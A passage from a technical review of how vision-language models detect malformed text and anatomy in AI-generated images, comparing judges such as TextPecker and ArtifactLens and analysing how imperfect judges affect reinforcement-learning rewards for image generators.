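Zhu and colleagues tried to solve this by teaching a VLM to mark malformed characters in its transcription. They generated text-heavy images with eight generators, including FLUX.1-dev, Qwen-Image and Seedream 3.0. Annotators corrected a text-recognition program's first transcription of each image, replacing a character with a special marker if blur, warping, or missing or extra strokes made it hard to recognise. They used a different marker for any English word whose letters had merged too badly to count.

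This produced about 690,000 labelled images and text regions. Chinese has thousands of characters, and each can be malformed in many ways, so the researchers added about 730,000 synthetic examples. In some of these, a program had deleted strokes, swapped them, or inserted strokes from other characters. The researchers fine-tuned two open VLMs, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B, on the combined data and called the result TextPecker.

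In the main test, a model had to transcribe the text in an image and mark the malformed characters. Its answer counted as correct only if it marked about as many characters as the annotators had. If they had marked 10, the model had to mark between 7 and 14. The table gives F1 scores for whole images.

| Model | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PP-OCRv5, a text-recognition program | 0.00 | 0.02 |
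| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| TextPecker, based on Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The test understates what existing models can do, although Zhu and colleagues call the result a near-total failure of those models. A text-recognition program has no marker for malformed characters, so its score doesn't measure what it can detect. The VLMs were told to use the marker for flawed characters that were "unrecognizable", so a model that recognised a damaged letter and wrote it down was arguably following instructions. A model that found five of ten malformed characters also got no credit, and only TextPecker was trained on the annotators' conventions.

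TextPecker also works on images from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a generator that was not among its training sources. On these images, the version based on InternVL3-8B had an F1 of 0.75, compared with zero for the original InternVL3-8B. With extremely stylised lettering, its F1 fell to 0.57 because it is hard to tell decorative letters from malformed ones.

### What training with TextPecker changed

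TextPecker's reward for a generated image is the average of two scores. The meaning score pairs the words in the transcription with the intended words so that the total edit distance is as small as possible, and penalises any words left over. The structure score is

1 − 5 × (malformed characters / all characters),

with zero as the minimum. The factor of 5 makes a single bad letter count for more. If "problem" has a malformed b and TextPecker marks it, the meaning score is 0.86, the structure score is 0.29, and the reward is 0.57. A program that read the word as "problem" would have given it 1.

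The researchers trained three generators with Flow-GRPO, which makes several images for each prompt and shifts the generator towards those with above-average rewards. They compared TextPecker's reward with one from a text-recognition program. The next table shows the average share of characters that TextPecker marked as malformed in images made from their main set of prompts.

| Generator and language | Before training | Text-recognition reward | TextPecker reward |
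| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, English | 32.9% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| FLUX.1-dev, English | 32.8% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Qwen-Image, English | 3.6% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Qwen-Image, Chinese | 6.7% | 4.7% | 2.7% |

Although the ordinary text-recognition reward cannot record a malformed letter, it achieved over 90% of TextPecker's reduction for the two weaker generators, probably because badly malformed letters often cause misreadings, which lower the reward. For Chinese, it achieved only half of TextPecker's reduction, so TextPecker's relative advantage was larger.

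Most of TextPecker's benefit seems to come from its more faithful transcriptions. When Zhu and colleagues used it only as the reader for FLUX.1-dev, with no separate structure score, the share of malformed characters fell from 2.4% to 1.6%. Adding the structure score lowered that share to 1.2%. The meaning score rose from 0.64 to 0.70 with TextPecker as the reader alone, and to 0.72 with the structure score added.

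The main weakness of these results is that TextPecker both supplied the reward and measured the outcome. A generator could learn to produce malformed letters that TextPecker fails to flag, and its scores would still improve. The paper includes example images but no human ratings.

TextPecker reports scores from the original evaluation methods of three text benchmarks. Its reward beat the text-recognition reward in nine of eleven comparisons and was very slightly worse in the other two. This is reasonable evidence that the words became more accurate, but these methods rely on ordinary text recognition, so they can't confirm that the letters were better formed.

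The two kinds of measurement disagreed in one case. On the benchmark CVTG-2K, Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained with TextPecker scored 8 points higher on the original measure than the version trained with text recognition, but 8 points lower on TextPecker's meaning score. Zhu and colleagues say ordinary text recognition can overrate malformed text, but malformed letters don't explain this disagreement, because the two versions had almost identical TextPecker structure scores, 0.944 and 0.943.

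Later systems try to make the feedback more precise. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas*, score each piece of text separately, so training can penalise a malformed subtitle without penalising a good title in the same image. *Decompose Radicals, Then Reward* (2026) breaks Chinese characters into their components and reports better structure and accuracy than with TextPecker or text-recognition rewards.

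### Rewards from VLMs without special training

Two other projects improved text with VLMs that had no training on malformed letters, which might seem to contradict Zhu and colleagues. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TextAlign*, give Qwen3.5-9B the image and the intended text, and ask for eight yes-or-no answers in three separate calls:

1. For the whole image, is there no readable text, and are any characters badly misshapen?
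2. At the level of words, is any word missing, added or replaced?
3. At the level of letters, is any letter missing, added or replaced?

The reward is the share of the eight defects that the model does not report. Only the question about misshapen characters is about the shape of the letters, so a malformed b that the model still recognises can lower the reward by at most one-eighth. Ten malformed letters also lower the reward by the same amount as one.

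Training with the method underlying Flow-GRPO raised the share of images with exactly the right words from 17% to 20% for FLUX.1-dev, and from 53% to 56% for Z-Image-Turbo. Removing the three letter-level questions eliminated the gain in FLUX.1-dev's edit-distance score. Cui and colleagues did not remove the question about misshapen characters on its own, so that question's contribution is unknown.

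Cui and colleagues measured these results with PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a VLM specialised in reading documents. Using a different model from the judge is an advantage over TextPecker's evaluation, but PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 is also one of the models that sometimes corrected scrambled words in Lee and colleagues' tests. For a second benchmark of long texts, Cui and colleagues used Qwen3.5-9B, the same model that had supplied the rewards. They also asked people to compare images, and people preferred the trained generators for both the accuracy of the text and how well it fitted the picture. Those votes are evidence of a real improvement, but they don't distinguish better spelling from better-shaped letters.

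Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, avoid asking for a verdict at all. They show the image to Qwen3-VL-32B with an instruction to transcribe it, and calculate how probable the model considers the intended text. The reward is the average logarithm of the probability of each token:

R = (1/n) × Σ log p(token t | image, instruction, earlier tokens of the intended text).

This can preserve evidence that is lost in a transcription. Suppose a missing stroke lowers the probability of the right character from 0.99 to 0.80. The model would still write the same character, but the character's contribution to the sum would fall from −0.01 to −0.22. *TextRefine* (2026) applies a similar idea to edited posters, using a text-recognition program's probability for the intended character.

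The method does not remove the influence of the model's expectations. The model receives the earlier part of the intended text, so it may give the next character a high probability because the phrase is familiar, even if the character is badly drawn. Liu and colleagues list subtle text errors as a case where the reward may fail.

On 5,000 product posters, the training raised the share with completely correct text from 68% to 75%. Another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, judged the text using a strict inspection prompt that was not part of the reward. The prompt requires the model to treat any character error as unacceptable, list the required text, transcribe the image character by character, compare the two, and give a score of 1 or 0.

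Such strictness may help with spelling, but the inspector is given the correct text before it reads the image, which could bias its reading. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a safer method for the generator Ideogram-4, in which a VLM transcribes the image without seeing the prompt. This keeps the prompt from biasing the transcription, though the VLM could still misread a garbled word as a common one.

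| Study | Source of the reward | Main result | Measured by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu and colleagues | TextPecker | Malformed characters from FLUX.1-dev: 1.2%, compared with 2.4% for a text-recognition reward | TextPecker |
| Cui and colleagues | Eight answers from Qwen3.5-9B | FLUX.1-dev images with exactly the right words: 17% to 20% | PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Probability of the intended text under Qwen3-VL-32B | Posters with completely correct text: 68% to 75% | Qwen3.5-Plus |

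These two projects could therefore have succeeded even if VLMs miss most malformed letters. A reward only has to rank images from the same prompt better than chance, which it can do from missing or misspelled words alone. The projects also mostly measured whether the words were right. Liu and colleagues show posters with fewer missing and extra strokes after training, but they didn't count these errors.

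### A direct test on Chinese characters

In *TextVerifier*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,358 Chinese characters from 308 generated images, and human annotators confirmed that 642 were wrong. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best general VLM they tested, found 54% of the wrong characters.

Garbled text is harder to detect in Chinese than in English. A wrong letter in English usually changes the word, so a text-recognition program can catch it, but a Chinese character with an extra stroke often still looks most like the intended one. Chen and colleagues show a clearly wrong character to which the program PP-OCRv6 gave a confidence above 0.99. Rewards based on probabilities may therefore be unreliable, because a model can assign a high probability to a badly drawn character.

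TextPecker found 77% of the wrong characters, but only 48% of the characters it flagged were actually wrong. Chen and colleagues were promoting a competing system. TextPecker also counts blur and misalignment as defects, so some of the disagreement is probably about definitions. Precision was also low partly because only 9% of the characters were wrong. These figures imply that TextPecker passed about 92% of the correct characters. At that rate, it would flag two or three characters on a poster with 30 correct ones.

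## Why do models miss artifacts, and how much do better prompts and examples help?

A VLM could miss a malformed hand for at least four reasons, and each would call for a different repair.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see | What should help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model reports a defect only on very strong evidence | Few reports, most of them correct | Telling it to flag doubtful cases, at the price of more false alarms |
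| Knowledge of how things normally look overrides the image | Answers that describe the normal version of a familiar object | Making the object harder to recognise, or making the model inspect each part |
| The defect is too small for the vision encoder to record | Misses concentrated among small defects | Enlarging the region |
| The model never learned what counts as a defect | Misses and false alarms together, and wrong descriptions | Labelled examples or further training |

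A model can have several of these problems at once. Youden's J helps distinguish the first from the other three. A model that only lowers its threshold gains recall but loses specificity, so its J usually changes little. Fixing any of the other three should raise J.

### A high threshold for reporting defects

On SALART-VQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same J despite very different recall, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a trade-off between sensitivity and false alarms. But the two models differ in many ways besides their thresholds, so it is more informative to keep the model the same and change the prompt.

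Wang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *PhyDetEx*, did this with video. They asked five open VLMs whether the motion in a clip was possible in the real world, using one prompt that gave no information about the clip's source and another that stated AI had generated it. They tested 535 generated clips that break a physical law and 650 real videos, for which the statement was false. The table shows each result without the statement and then with it.

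| Model | Impossible clips flagged | Real clips passed | Youden's J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 52%, then 87% | 77%, then 48% | 0.29, then 0.36 |
| InternVL2.5 26B | 65%, then 90% | 78%, then 52% | 0.43, then 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 53%, then 65% | 74%, then 70% | 0.27, then 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 46%, then 61% | 95%, then 82% | 0.41, then 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 51%, then 56% | 88%, then 87% | 0.40, then 0.43 |

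When told the clips were AI-generated, all five models flagged more impossible clips but also accepted fewer real ones. These two effects cancelled out for InternVL2.5 26B, while the other four models gained between 0.03 and 0.08 in J, so most of the change came from a lower threshold for flagging clips.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have some understanding of physics but assume that a video is real, because most of their training videos were real. They also point out that the explanations improved, with InternVL2.5 26B's average score for explaining the violation rising from 2.9 to 3.8 out of 5. But a model that calls an impossible clip plausible can hardly explain what is wrong with it, so this score would rise as the model flagged more clips, even if its explanations were no better.

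A wrong assumption about the source can't fully explain why models miss artifacts in images. Burgess and colleagues stated in their basic prompt that the image was AI-generated, but GPT-4o still flagged only 13.5% of the defective images.

### Expectation overriding the image

Counting mistakes need a different explanation, because a question like "How many legs does this animal have?" doesn't ask the model to report a defect. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added one leg to pictures of 91 familiar animals and asked five leading VLMs this question. The models made no mistakes on a sample of unaltered pictures. On the altered ones they were right 2.12% of the time, and 94% of their wrong answers gave the normal number of legs. GPT-5, which they tested later, was right 4.76% of the time. People could count the legs almost perfectly after two seconds.

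Newer models do better on a broader test, but they make the same kind of mistake. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) introduced 554 pairs of pictures in which the second has an unusual number of some part, such as a giraffe with five heads or a hand with seven fingers. It tested 16 VLMs, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, compared with 98.9% and 97.5% for the majority vote of 25 people.

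The models gave the normal number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and some other wrong number for only 11.4%. Poor counting alone would have spread the errors over many numbers. The multiple-choice questions always offered the normal number, but the models gave it just as often when completing a sentence in their own words.

The models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. They gave the normal number 64–67% of the time when the researchers removed a part, compared with 22–36% when the researchers added one. A judge may therefore be more likely to miss a hand with four fingers than one with six.

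The effect depends on the subject of the image. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5's counting accuracy fell from 93.2% on original images to 15.1% on altered ones, and 84.5% of its answers on the altered images followed the usual pattern. But on industrial images, GPT-5 did better on the altered versions (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%).

Vo and colleagues also tested whether the vision encoder or the language model is responsible for missing the extra leg in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open VLM. They trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones, and it was right 95% of the time. The full VLM, which uses the same encoder, was right only 50% of the time and answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. A classifier trained on the last layer of the language model was still 89% accurate. Vo and colleagues conclude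 that the encoder detects the leg and the language model overrides that information.

This is suggestive, but an image editor had added the fifth legs, so the classifier may have learned to recognise traces of editing. This VLM's language model also has only half a billion parameters, so a larger one might use the encoder's output better.

Simple remedies recover only a small part of the lost accuracy. The table shows how much each one raised average accuracy on altered images.

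| Change | Study | Gain in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling the model to rely only on what is visible | Vo and colleagues | 1.9 |
| Asking it to double-check its answer | Vo and colleagues | 2.7 |
| Removing the background | Vo and colleagues | 21.1 |
| Warning it that counts may be unrealistic | Alzahrani and colleagues | 4.3 |
| Blurring everything except the parts to count | Alzahrani and colleagues | 4.3 |
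| Switching on step-by-step reasoning in four open models | Alzahrani and colleagues | 3.8 |
| Increasing the model's attention to the parts to count | Alzahrani and colleagues | 3.3 |

Removing the background helped most, which fits the idea that recognising a familiar subject triggers the familiar answer. But it brought accuracy to only 38%, and a judge can't blur or remove the right regions without first locating them. The gain from attention is an upper estimate, because the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model.

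Labelled examples gave mixed results. Vo and colleagues showed two models one normal animal and one five-legged animal, each with the correct count. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 25.3%, but o4-mini's rose only from 0.2% to 1.8%, partly because it sometimes doubted the labels. With a more emphatic label and a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs, GPT-4.1 reached 60.8%. But the hint was true of every test image, so the result doesn't show how often the hint would make the model miscount a normal animal.

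Models trained to point at each object they count did much better. Moondream-2B, which has only 2 billion parameters, counted the legs correctly in 74% of the pictures. Molmo-72B was right 90% of the time when it pointed, but it often answered without pointing.

Expectation probably explains many missed artifacts as well. The same process seems to occur when models silently correct misspelled words, and when VLMs report what the prompt was meant to produce, as Zhao and colleagues found they tend to do. It doesn't explain why some judges report defects in ordinary photographs, or why models miss an absent shadow when they cannot infer where it should fall, since they then have no expectation that could override the image.

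### Small defects and missing concepts

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models repeated the memorised answer to a classic optical illusion after the picture had changed, and it lists low image resolution among the possible causes. Models can miss small details. Vo and colleagues found that models correctly counted the altered elements of car logos only 0.4% of the time, compared with 17.6% for shoe logos, which take up more of the picture.

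But size can't be the main cause. Vo and colleagues' results changed little when they resized the images to between 384 and 1,152 pixels on the longer side. The parts that models miscount in CounterCount are large enough for people to count at a glance in a 480-by-480-pixel picture. And on SALART-VQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did worst on large errors such as a third leg.

It is harder to test whether a model lacks a concept, but further training gives some evidence. Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the captions of real videos to describe something impossible, then gave the new captions to a video generator. They trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on 2,588 pairs made this way. After training, the model flagged 86% of the impossible clips and passed 87% of the real ones on the test described above. J rose from 0.35 to 0.74, much more than any model gained from the statement in the prompt.

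In the training pairs, every physically possible clip was real and every impossible one was generated, so the model could have learned to flag generated videos. A second test makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. Its 250 physically possible clips include 102 generated ones, and the trained model wrongly flagged only 27 of the 250. Even if all 27 were generated, it passed the other 75 generated clips. J on this test rose from 0.44 to 0.65.

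Wang and colleagues believe that the training unlocked knowledge the model already had, because it used only 2,588 pairs. But the results would look much the same if the model had learned something new. A lower threshold for flagging clips can't explain the results, because the model flagged more impossible clips and fewer possible ones after training.

### How ArtifactLens works

ArtifactLens, the system that Burgess and colleagues built, tries to get similar benefits without changing the VLM. It decides whether an image contains a defective human body, and it needs at most 5,000 labelled images from the collection in question. It has five main parts:

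1. **Specialists.** The system asks a separate question for each type of defect, such as a deformed face or a missing leg. The types come from the labels of the collection, with rare ones merged.
2. **Cropping.** An object detector finds every face, hand or person, depending on the question. The VLM receives an enlarged crop along with the full image. A crop of a hand includes a wide margin, because a hand is hard to judge without its surroundings.
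3. **Retrieved examples.** The prompt includes ten labelled images that resemble the one under examination, half of them with the defect. CLIP, a model that represents images as lists of numbers, supplies the measure of resemblance.
4. **Opposite pairs.** The system can arrange the examples in pairs of similar images with opposite labels, such as two people waving, one of them with a malformed hand. The contrast should make it clearer what the label refers to.
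5. **Instructions with different thresholds.** A language model writes many versions of the instruction, and the system keeps those that give the best results on labelled images set aside for this purpose.

When Burgess and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro write instructions freely, 96% of them told the judge to flag only clear cases, and none encouraged it to flag doubtful ones. Asking for a variety of thresholds didn't help, so they drew a number between 0 and 100 for each instruction and asked for one that required that percentage of confidence before flagging a case. After this change, 74% of the instructions favoured flagging doubtful cases. With a single VLM call per image, Gemini's average F1 rose from 0.687 to 0.780.

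The system flags an image if any specialist flags any crop. This raises recall, but it also raises the false alarm rate. If seven specialists each examined one crop and independently flagged 5% of artifact-free crops by mistake, the system would flag about 30% of artifact-free images.

### Scores on five collections

Burgess and colleagues tested the system on AbHuman, the Human Artifact Dataset, the test images of MagicData340K, and two smaller collections. Of the smaller two, SynArtifact has older images from Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, and AIGC-HA focuses on missing and extra body parts. The table gives F1 scores. "Zero-shot" means the VLM received an instruction but no examples. We used the share of defective images to calculate the scores for always answering "artifact".

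| Collection | Images with an artifact | Always "artifact" | Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero-shot | Gemini 2.5 Pro in ArtifactLens | GPT-4o, zero-shot | GPT-4o in ArtifactLens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIGC-HA | 65.4% | 0.791 | 0.504 | 0.759 | 0.347 | 0.796 |
| Human Artifact Dataset | 70.6% | 0.828 | 0.451 | 0.840 | 0.038 | 0.814 |
| AbHuman | 70.2% | 0.825 | 0.663 | 0.841 | 0.377 | 0.822 |
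| MagicData340K | 66.6% | 0.800 | 0.623 | 0.849 | 0.106 | 0.817 |
| SynArtifact | 65.4% | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.798 | 0.437 | 0.760 |
| Published average | | | 0.560 | 0.817 | 0.217 | 0.802 |

The published averages slightly exaggerate the gains, because the zero-shot averages match the mean of only four of the five collections, with SynArtifact left out. Averaged over all five, the zero-shot scores would be 0.606 for Gemini and 0.261 for GPT-4o. The gains are still large, and Burgess and colleagues take them as evidence that VLMs already have the ability to detect artifacts and only need help using it.

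The third column weakens that conclusion. On average, 67.6% of the images have an artifact, so a judge that always answered "artifact" would have an F1 of about 0.81. ArtifactLens scores only about 0.01 higher with Gemini and slightly lower with GPT-4o. The smaller version of the system, with 400 labelled images, has an F1 of 0.744.

### How much was only a lower threshold?

The published averages of precision and recall allow a rough estimate of specificity. The estimate assumes a set of 1,000 images, 676 with an artifact and 324 without.

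- Zero-shot, Gemini has a recall of 0.435, so it flags 294 of the 676 defective images. Its precision is 0.817, so it flags 294 / 0.817 = 360 images in total, including 66 sound ones. Its specificity is 1 − 66/324 = 0.80, and J is 0.435 + 0.80 − 1, or about 0.23.
- In ArtifactLens, its recall is 0.906, so it flags 612 defective images. Its precision is 0.755, so it flags 811 in total, including 199 sound ones. Its specificity is 1 − 199/324 = 0.39, and J is about 0.29.

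The same calculation gives the last two columns for the other judges. MagicAssessor is the detector that the MagicMirror team trained, and HADM is a detector trained on the Human Artifact Dataset.

| Judge | Recall | Precision | Estimated specificity | Estimated J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero-shot | 0.435 | 0.817 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in ArtifactLens | 0.906 | 0.755 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
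| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 0.135 | 0.807 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o in ArtifactLens | 0.865 | 0.766 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, zero-shot | 0.254 | 0.789 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash in ArtifactLens | 0.778 | 0.752 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, zero-shot | 0.009 | 0.646 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B in ArtifactLens | 0.376 | 0.780 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| MagicAssessor | 0.720 | 0.808 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
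| HADM | 0.759 | 0.773 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

We calculated these approximate estimates ourselves by treating averages over several collections as if they came from a single one, and small differences between the estimates mean little. Leaving SynArtifact out of the zero-shot calculation changes the share of defective images to 68.2%, but Gemini's J is still about 0.23 and GPT-4o's about 0.07.

J can also change somewhat when only the threshold moves, so comparing two J values doesn't fully separate a threshold change from better discrimination. A standard model of detection assumes that a judge gives every image a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold, and that the scores of sound and defective images form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Under this model, zero-shot Gemini would have to flag about 74% of sound images to reach a recall of 0.906 just by lowering its threshold.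 In ArtifactLens, Gemini reached that recall while flagging about 61%. GPT-4o would have to flag about 76% of sound images to reach its recall of 0.865 the same way, but it flagged about 55%.

So both models became better at telling defective images from sound ones, GPT-4o much more than Gemini, but this improvement accounts for little of the gain in F1. Under the same assumptions, a lower threshold alone would have raised F1 to about 0.80 for Gemini and 0.78 for GPT-4o, more than 90% of the gain in each case.

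The low specificity matters more when artifacts are rare. If only 50 of 1,000 images had artifacts, ArtifactLens with Gemini would flag about 45 of them, along with about 580 of the 950 images without artifacts. No judge could get close to a J of 1 on this data, though, since even the panel in Burgess and colleagues' human study often disagreed with the labels.

The comparison with trained detectors is also less favourable to ArtifactLens than it looks. Burgess and colleagues report that ArtifactLens with Gemini beats the best trained detector by 8% on F1, but MagicAssessor has the highest estimated J. ArtifactLens also received labelled examples from every collection, whereas each detector was trained on one source. HADM scored 0.865 on the Human Artifact Dataset, better than ArtifactLens with either model, but only 0.611 on AIGC-HA. ArtifactLens has a practical advantage because a developer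 can adapt it to a new collection by swapping the examples.

### Which parts made the difference

Burgess and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. They label these results as coming from the MagicData340K test images. The average covers the two Gemini and two GPT models, and all figures are F1 scores.

| Version | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | Average of four models |
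| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One VLM call, basic instruction | 0.579 | 0.173 | 0.305 |
| One call, optimised instruction | 0.767 | 0.252 | 0.460 |
| One call, examples | 0.823 | 0.724 | 0.684 |
| One call, both | 0.834 | 0.742 | 0.729 |
| Specialists, basic instruction | 0.733 | 0.271 | 0.424 |
| Specialists, optimised instruction | 0.800 | 0.358 | 0.515 |
| Specialists, examples | 0.846 | 0.819 | 0.758 |
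| Full system | 0.849 | 0.817 | 0.780 |

Examples helped most, and once the system had them, better instructions and specialists added little. With Gemini, a single call with examples and an optimised instruction was nearly as good as the full system and cost much less.

The results suggest that the two models missed artifacts for different reasons. Gemini improved a lot with instructions alone, which is consistent with it mainly needing instructions to flag doubtful cases. GPT-4o improved little until the prompt included examples, which is more consistent with it lacking a concept of the artifacts. However, the paper is inconsistent on this point, because a separate comparison gives GPT-4o an F1 of 0.786 with an optimised instruction and no examples.

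Most of the benefit came from simply including labelled examples. With a single call, ten random examples raised the average F1 from 0.305 to 0.621. Choosing similar images raised it to 0.649, and arranging them in opposite pairs raised it to 0.684. Random examples from these collections mostly show artifacts, which also signals that artifacts are common and probably lowers the model's threshold for reporting them. The gain from pairing is more likely to have come from the models learning what a defect looks like, since half of the examples were free of artifacts whether or not they were paired.

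Choosing instructions by F1 also favors those that flag more images, since most of these images are defective. A developer who expects few artifacts could use the same method but choose the instruction with the highest J, or the one with the best precision at an acceptable recall.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of cropping from that of using specialists. With the basic instruction, adding both raised the average F1 by 0.12, but some of that gain must come from the rule that a single flag is enough. The gain is therefore weak evidence that models missed defects because the defects were small.

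### Animals, objects and interactions

This approach suits human bodies because many labelled images exist and correct anatomy hardly varies. Burgess and colleagues also tried examples and optimised instructions, without specialists, on other categories from MagicData340K. The table gives F1 scores before and after these changes.

| Defect | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animal anatomy | 0.488, then 0.676 | 0.352, then 0.612 |
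| Interactions between objects | 0.456, then 0.531 | 0.229, then 0.454 |
| Object shape | 0.401, then 0.403 | 0.230, then 0.364 |

Gemini gained almost nothing on object shape, possibly because objects vary far more than hands. Ten retrieved pictures may show what a normal hand looks like, but they are less likely to include the particular car or coffee machine that the generator got wrong.

The absolute scores are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report what share of the images had defects in these categories. If a quarter of the images had a misshapen object, a judge that always answered "artifact" would have an F1 of 0.40, the same as Gemini's. By contrast, the same method raised Gemini's F1 for telling generated images from real ones from 0.922 to 0.998.

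## What happens when a judge that misses artifacts supplies the training reward?

A judge that misses a defect when filtering finished images lets one bad image through, but if developers train a generator on the judge's scores, the same blind spot affects every image the generator makes afterwards. This happens because training makes high-scoring images more likely, even when the judge has overlooked their defects. The damage depends on how well the judge separates clean images from defective ones, and on what the other rewards favour. In the most direct experiments so far, malformed objects and bodies appeared under every standard reward. Adding a reward aimed at artifacts seems to have helped, although no person rated the results.

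### How a reward trains a generator

Most recent methods use reinforcement learning, in which a generator learns from scores for its own images instead of from examples of good ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe the usual loop for language models, and it is much the same for images:

1. **Sampling.** The generator makes several images for the same prompt.
2. **Scoring.** A judge or another reward model gives each image a number.
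3. **Comparison.** The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward, and usually divides the result by the standard deviation. This gives the image's advantage.
4. **Update.** The program adjusts the generator so that images with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, each update used 24 images for each of 48 prompts, so a run of 150 updates required scores for about 173,000 images, far more than people could check.

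Suppose a judge gives 1 to an image it considers clean and 0 to an image it flags. For one prompt, the generator makes four images, two of them with a mangled hand, and the judge flags only one. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75. Subtracting the average gives three images an advantage of +0.25 and one an advantage of −0.75, before the division. Training therefore reinforces the mangled hand that the judge missed as strongly as the two sound ones. If the judge had missed both mangled hands, all four advantages would be zero and the generator would learn nothing from that prompt.

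### Why Youden's J sets the direction

A clean image earns 1 whenever the judge passes it, so its expected reward equals the judge's specificity. A defective image earns 1 only when the judge misses the defect, so its expected reward is 1 − recall. The comparison step subtracts the same group average from both, which cancels out when we take the difference:

expected advantage of a clean image over a defective one = specificity − (1 − recall) = recall + specificity − 1 = J.

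If the program also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, the difference becomes J/σ. Rad and colleagues derive the same expression and predict from it that the share of bad outputs will shrink if J is above zero, drift without direction if J is zero, and grow if J is below zero. In their model, a low but positive J only slows the improvement, and the generator still ends up where a perfect judge would have taken it. They tested this by corrupting the rewards of a small language model that was learning to write Python programs. Improvement turned to decline at a J of about zero, as predicted.

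This would make weak judges more useful if they supplied the only reward, but developers usually combine several. Suppose a second reward, for visual appeal, averages 0.2 higher for defective images, perhaps because busier scenes look better and also contain more mistakes. The table shows the sum of the two rewards for two hypothetical judges whose J values match those of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on SALART-VQA.

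| | Judge with J = 0.05 | Judge with J = 0.77 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Specificity | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Judge's reward for a clean image | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Judge's reward for a defective image | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Extra appeal of a defective image | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total advantage of a clean image | −0.15 | +0.57 |

Training with the first judge makes defective images more common, even though this judge never flags a clean image. A developer could give the judge's reward more weight, but the weight would have to exceed 4 just to keep defective images from becoming more common. The second judge would need a weight of only 0.26.

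The first judge also flags no images in about 54% of groups of 24 that contain 12 defective images. Its reward has no effect on those groups, but the reward for appeal still does.

Some methods divide each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, which gives more weight to flags from a judge that rarely raises them. If half the images are defective, the first judge's 0.05 becomes about 0.32 and the second judge's 0.77 becomes about 1.55. But the division can also magnify the appeal reward. If the appeal scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 0.2 becomes 0.67, which still outweighs the first judge's 0.32.

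### What an average J hides

A judge can have a decent overall J and still be unable to detect one kind of defect. Suppose half of a generator's defective images have extra fingers and half have a wrong shadow. The judge flags 90% of the extra fingers, 10% of the wrong shadows and 10% of the clean images. Its overall recall is 0.5 and its specificity is 0.9, so its overall J is 0.4, but J is 0.8 for fingers and zero for shadows.

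Training on this judge would gradually remove the extra fingers but not the wrong shadows. As extra fingers become a smaller share of the artifacts, the judge's overall J falls towards zero, although the judge hasn't changed. A developer who measured J only before training would expect steady progress and would instead see it stop. If any other reward happened to favour pictures with wrong shadows, the judge would not counteract it. This is a realistic risk, since VLMs detect many malformed hands but are close to chance on the direction of shadows.

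Some evidence for this comes from code. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on software tests that let some faulty programs pass. These tests still had a J above zero, and training did not amplify the errors on average. But nearly half of the reward given in error went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks identifiable beforehand. The researchers conclude that averages are too coarse for checking a reward.

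Even a perfect judge can only strengthen what the generator already draws. If 1% of a generator's pictures of a difficult scene have correct shadows, only about 21% of groups of 24 pictures will contain at least one correct picture. In the other groups, the judge has no correct shadow to reward.

### How false alarms could teach avoidance

The judge's recall and specificity can also depend on what an image shows, in which case a generator can raise its reward by changing what it depicts. This is an inference from how training works, and nobody seems to have measured it directly.

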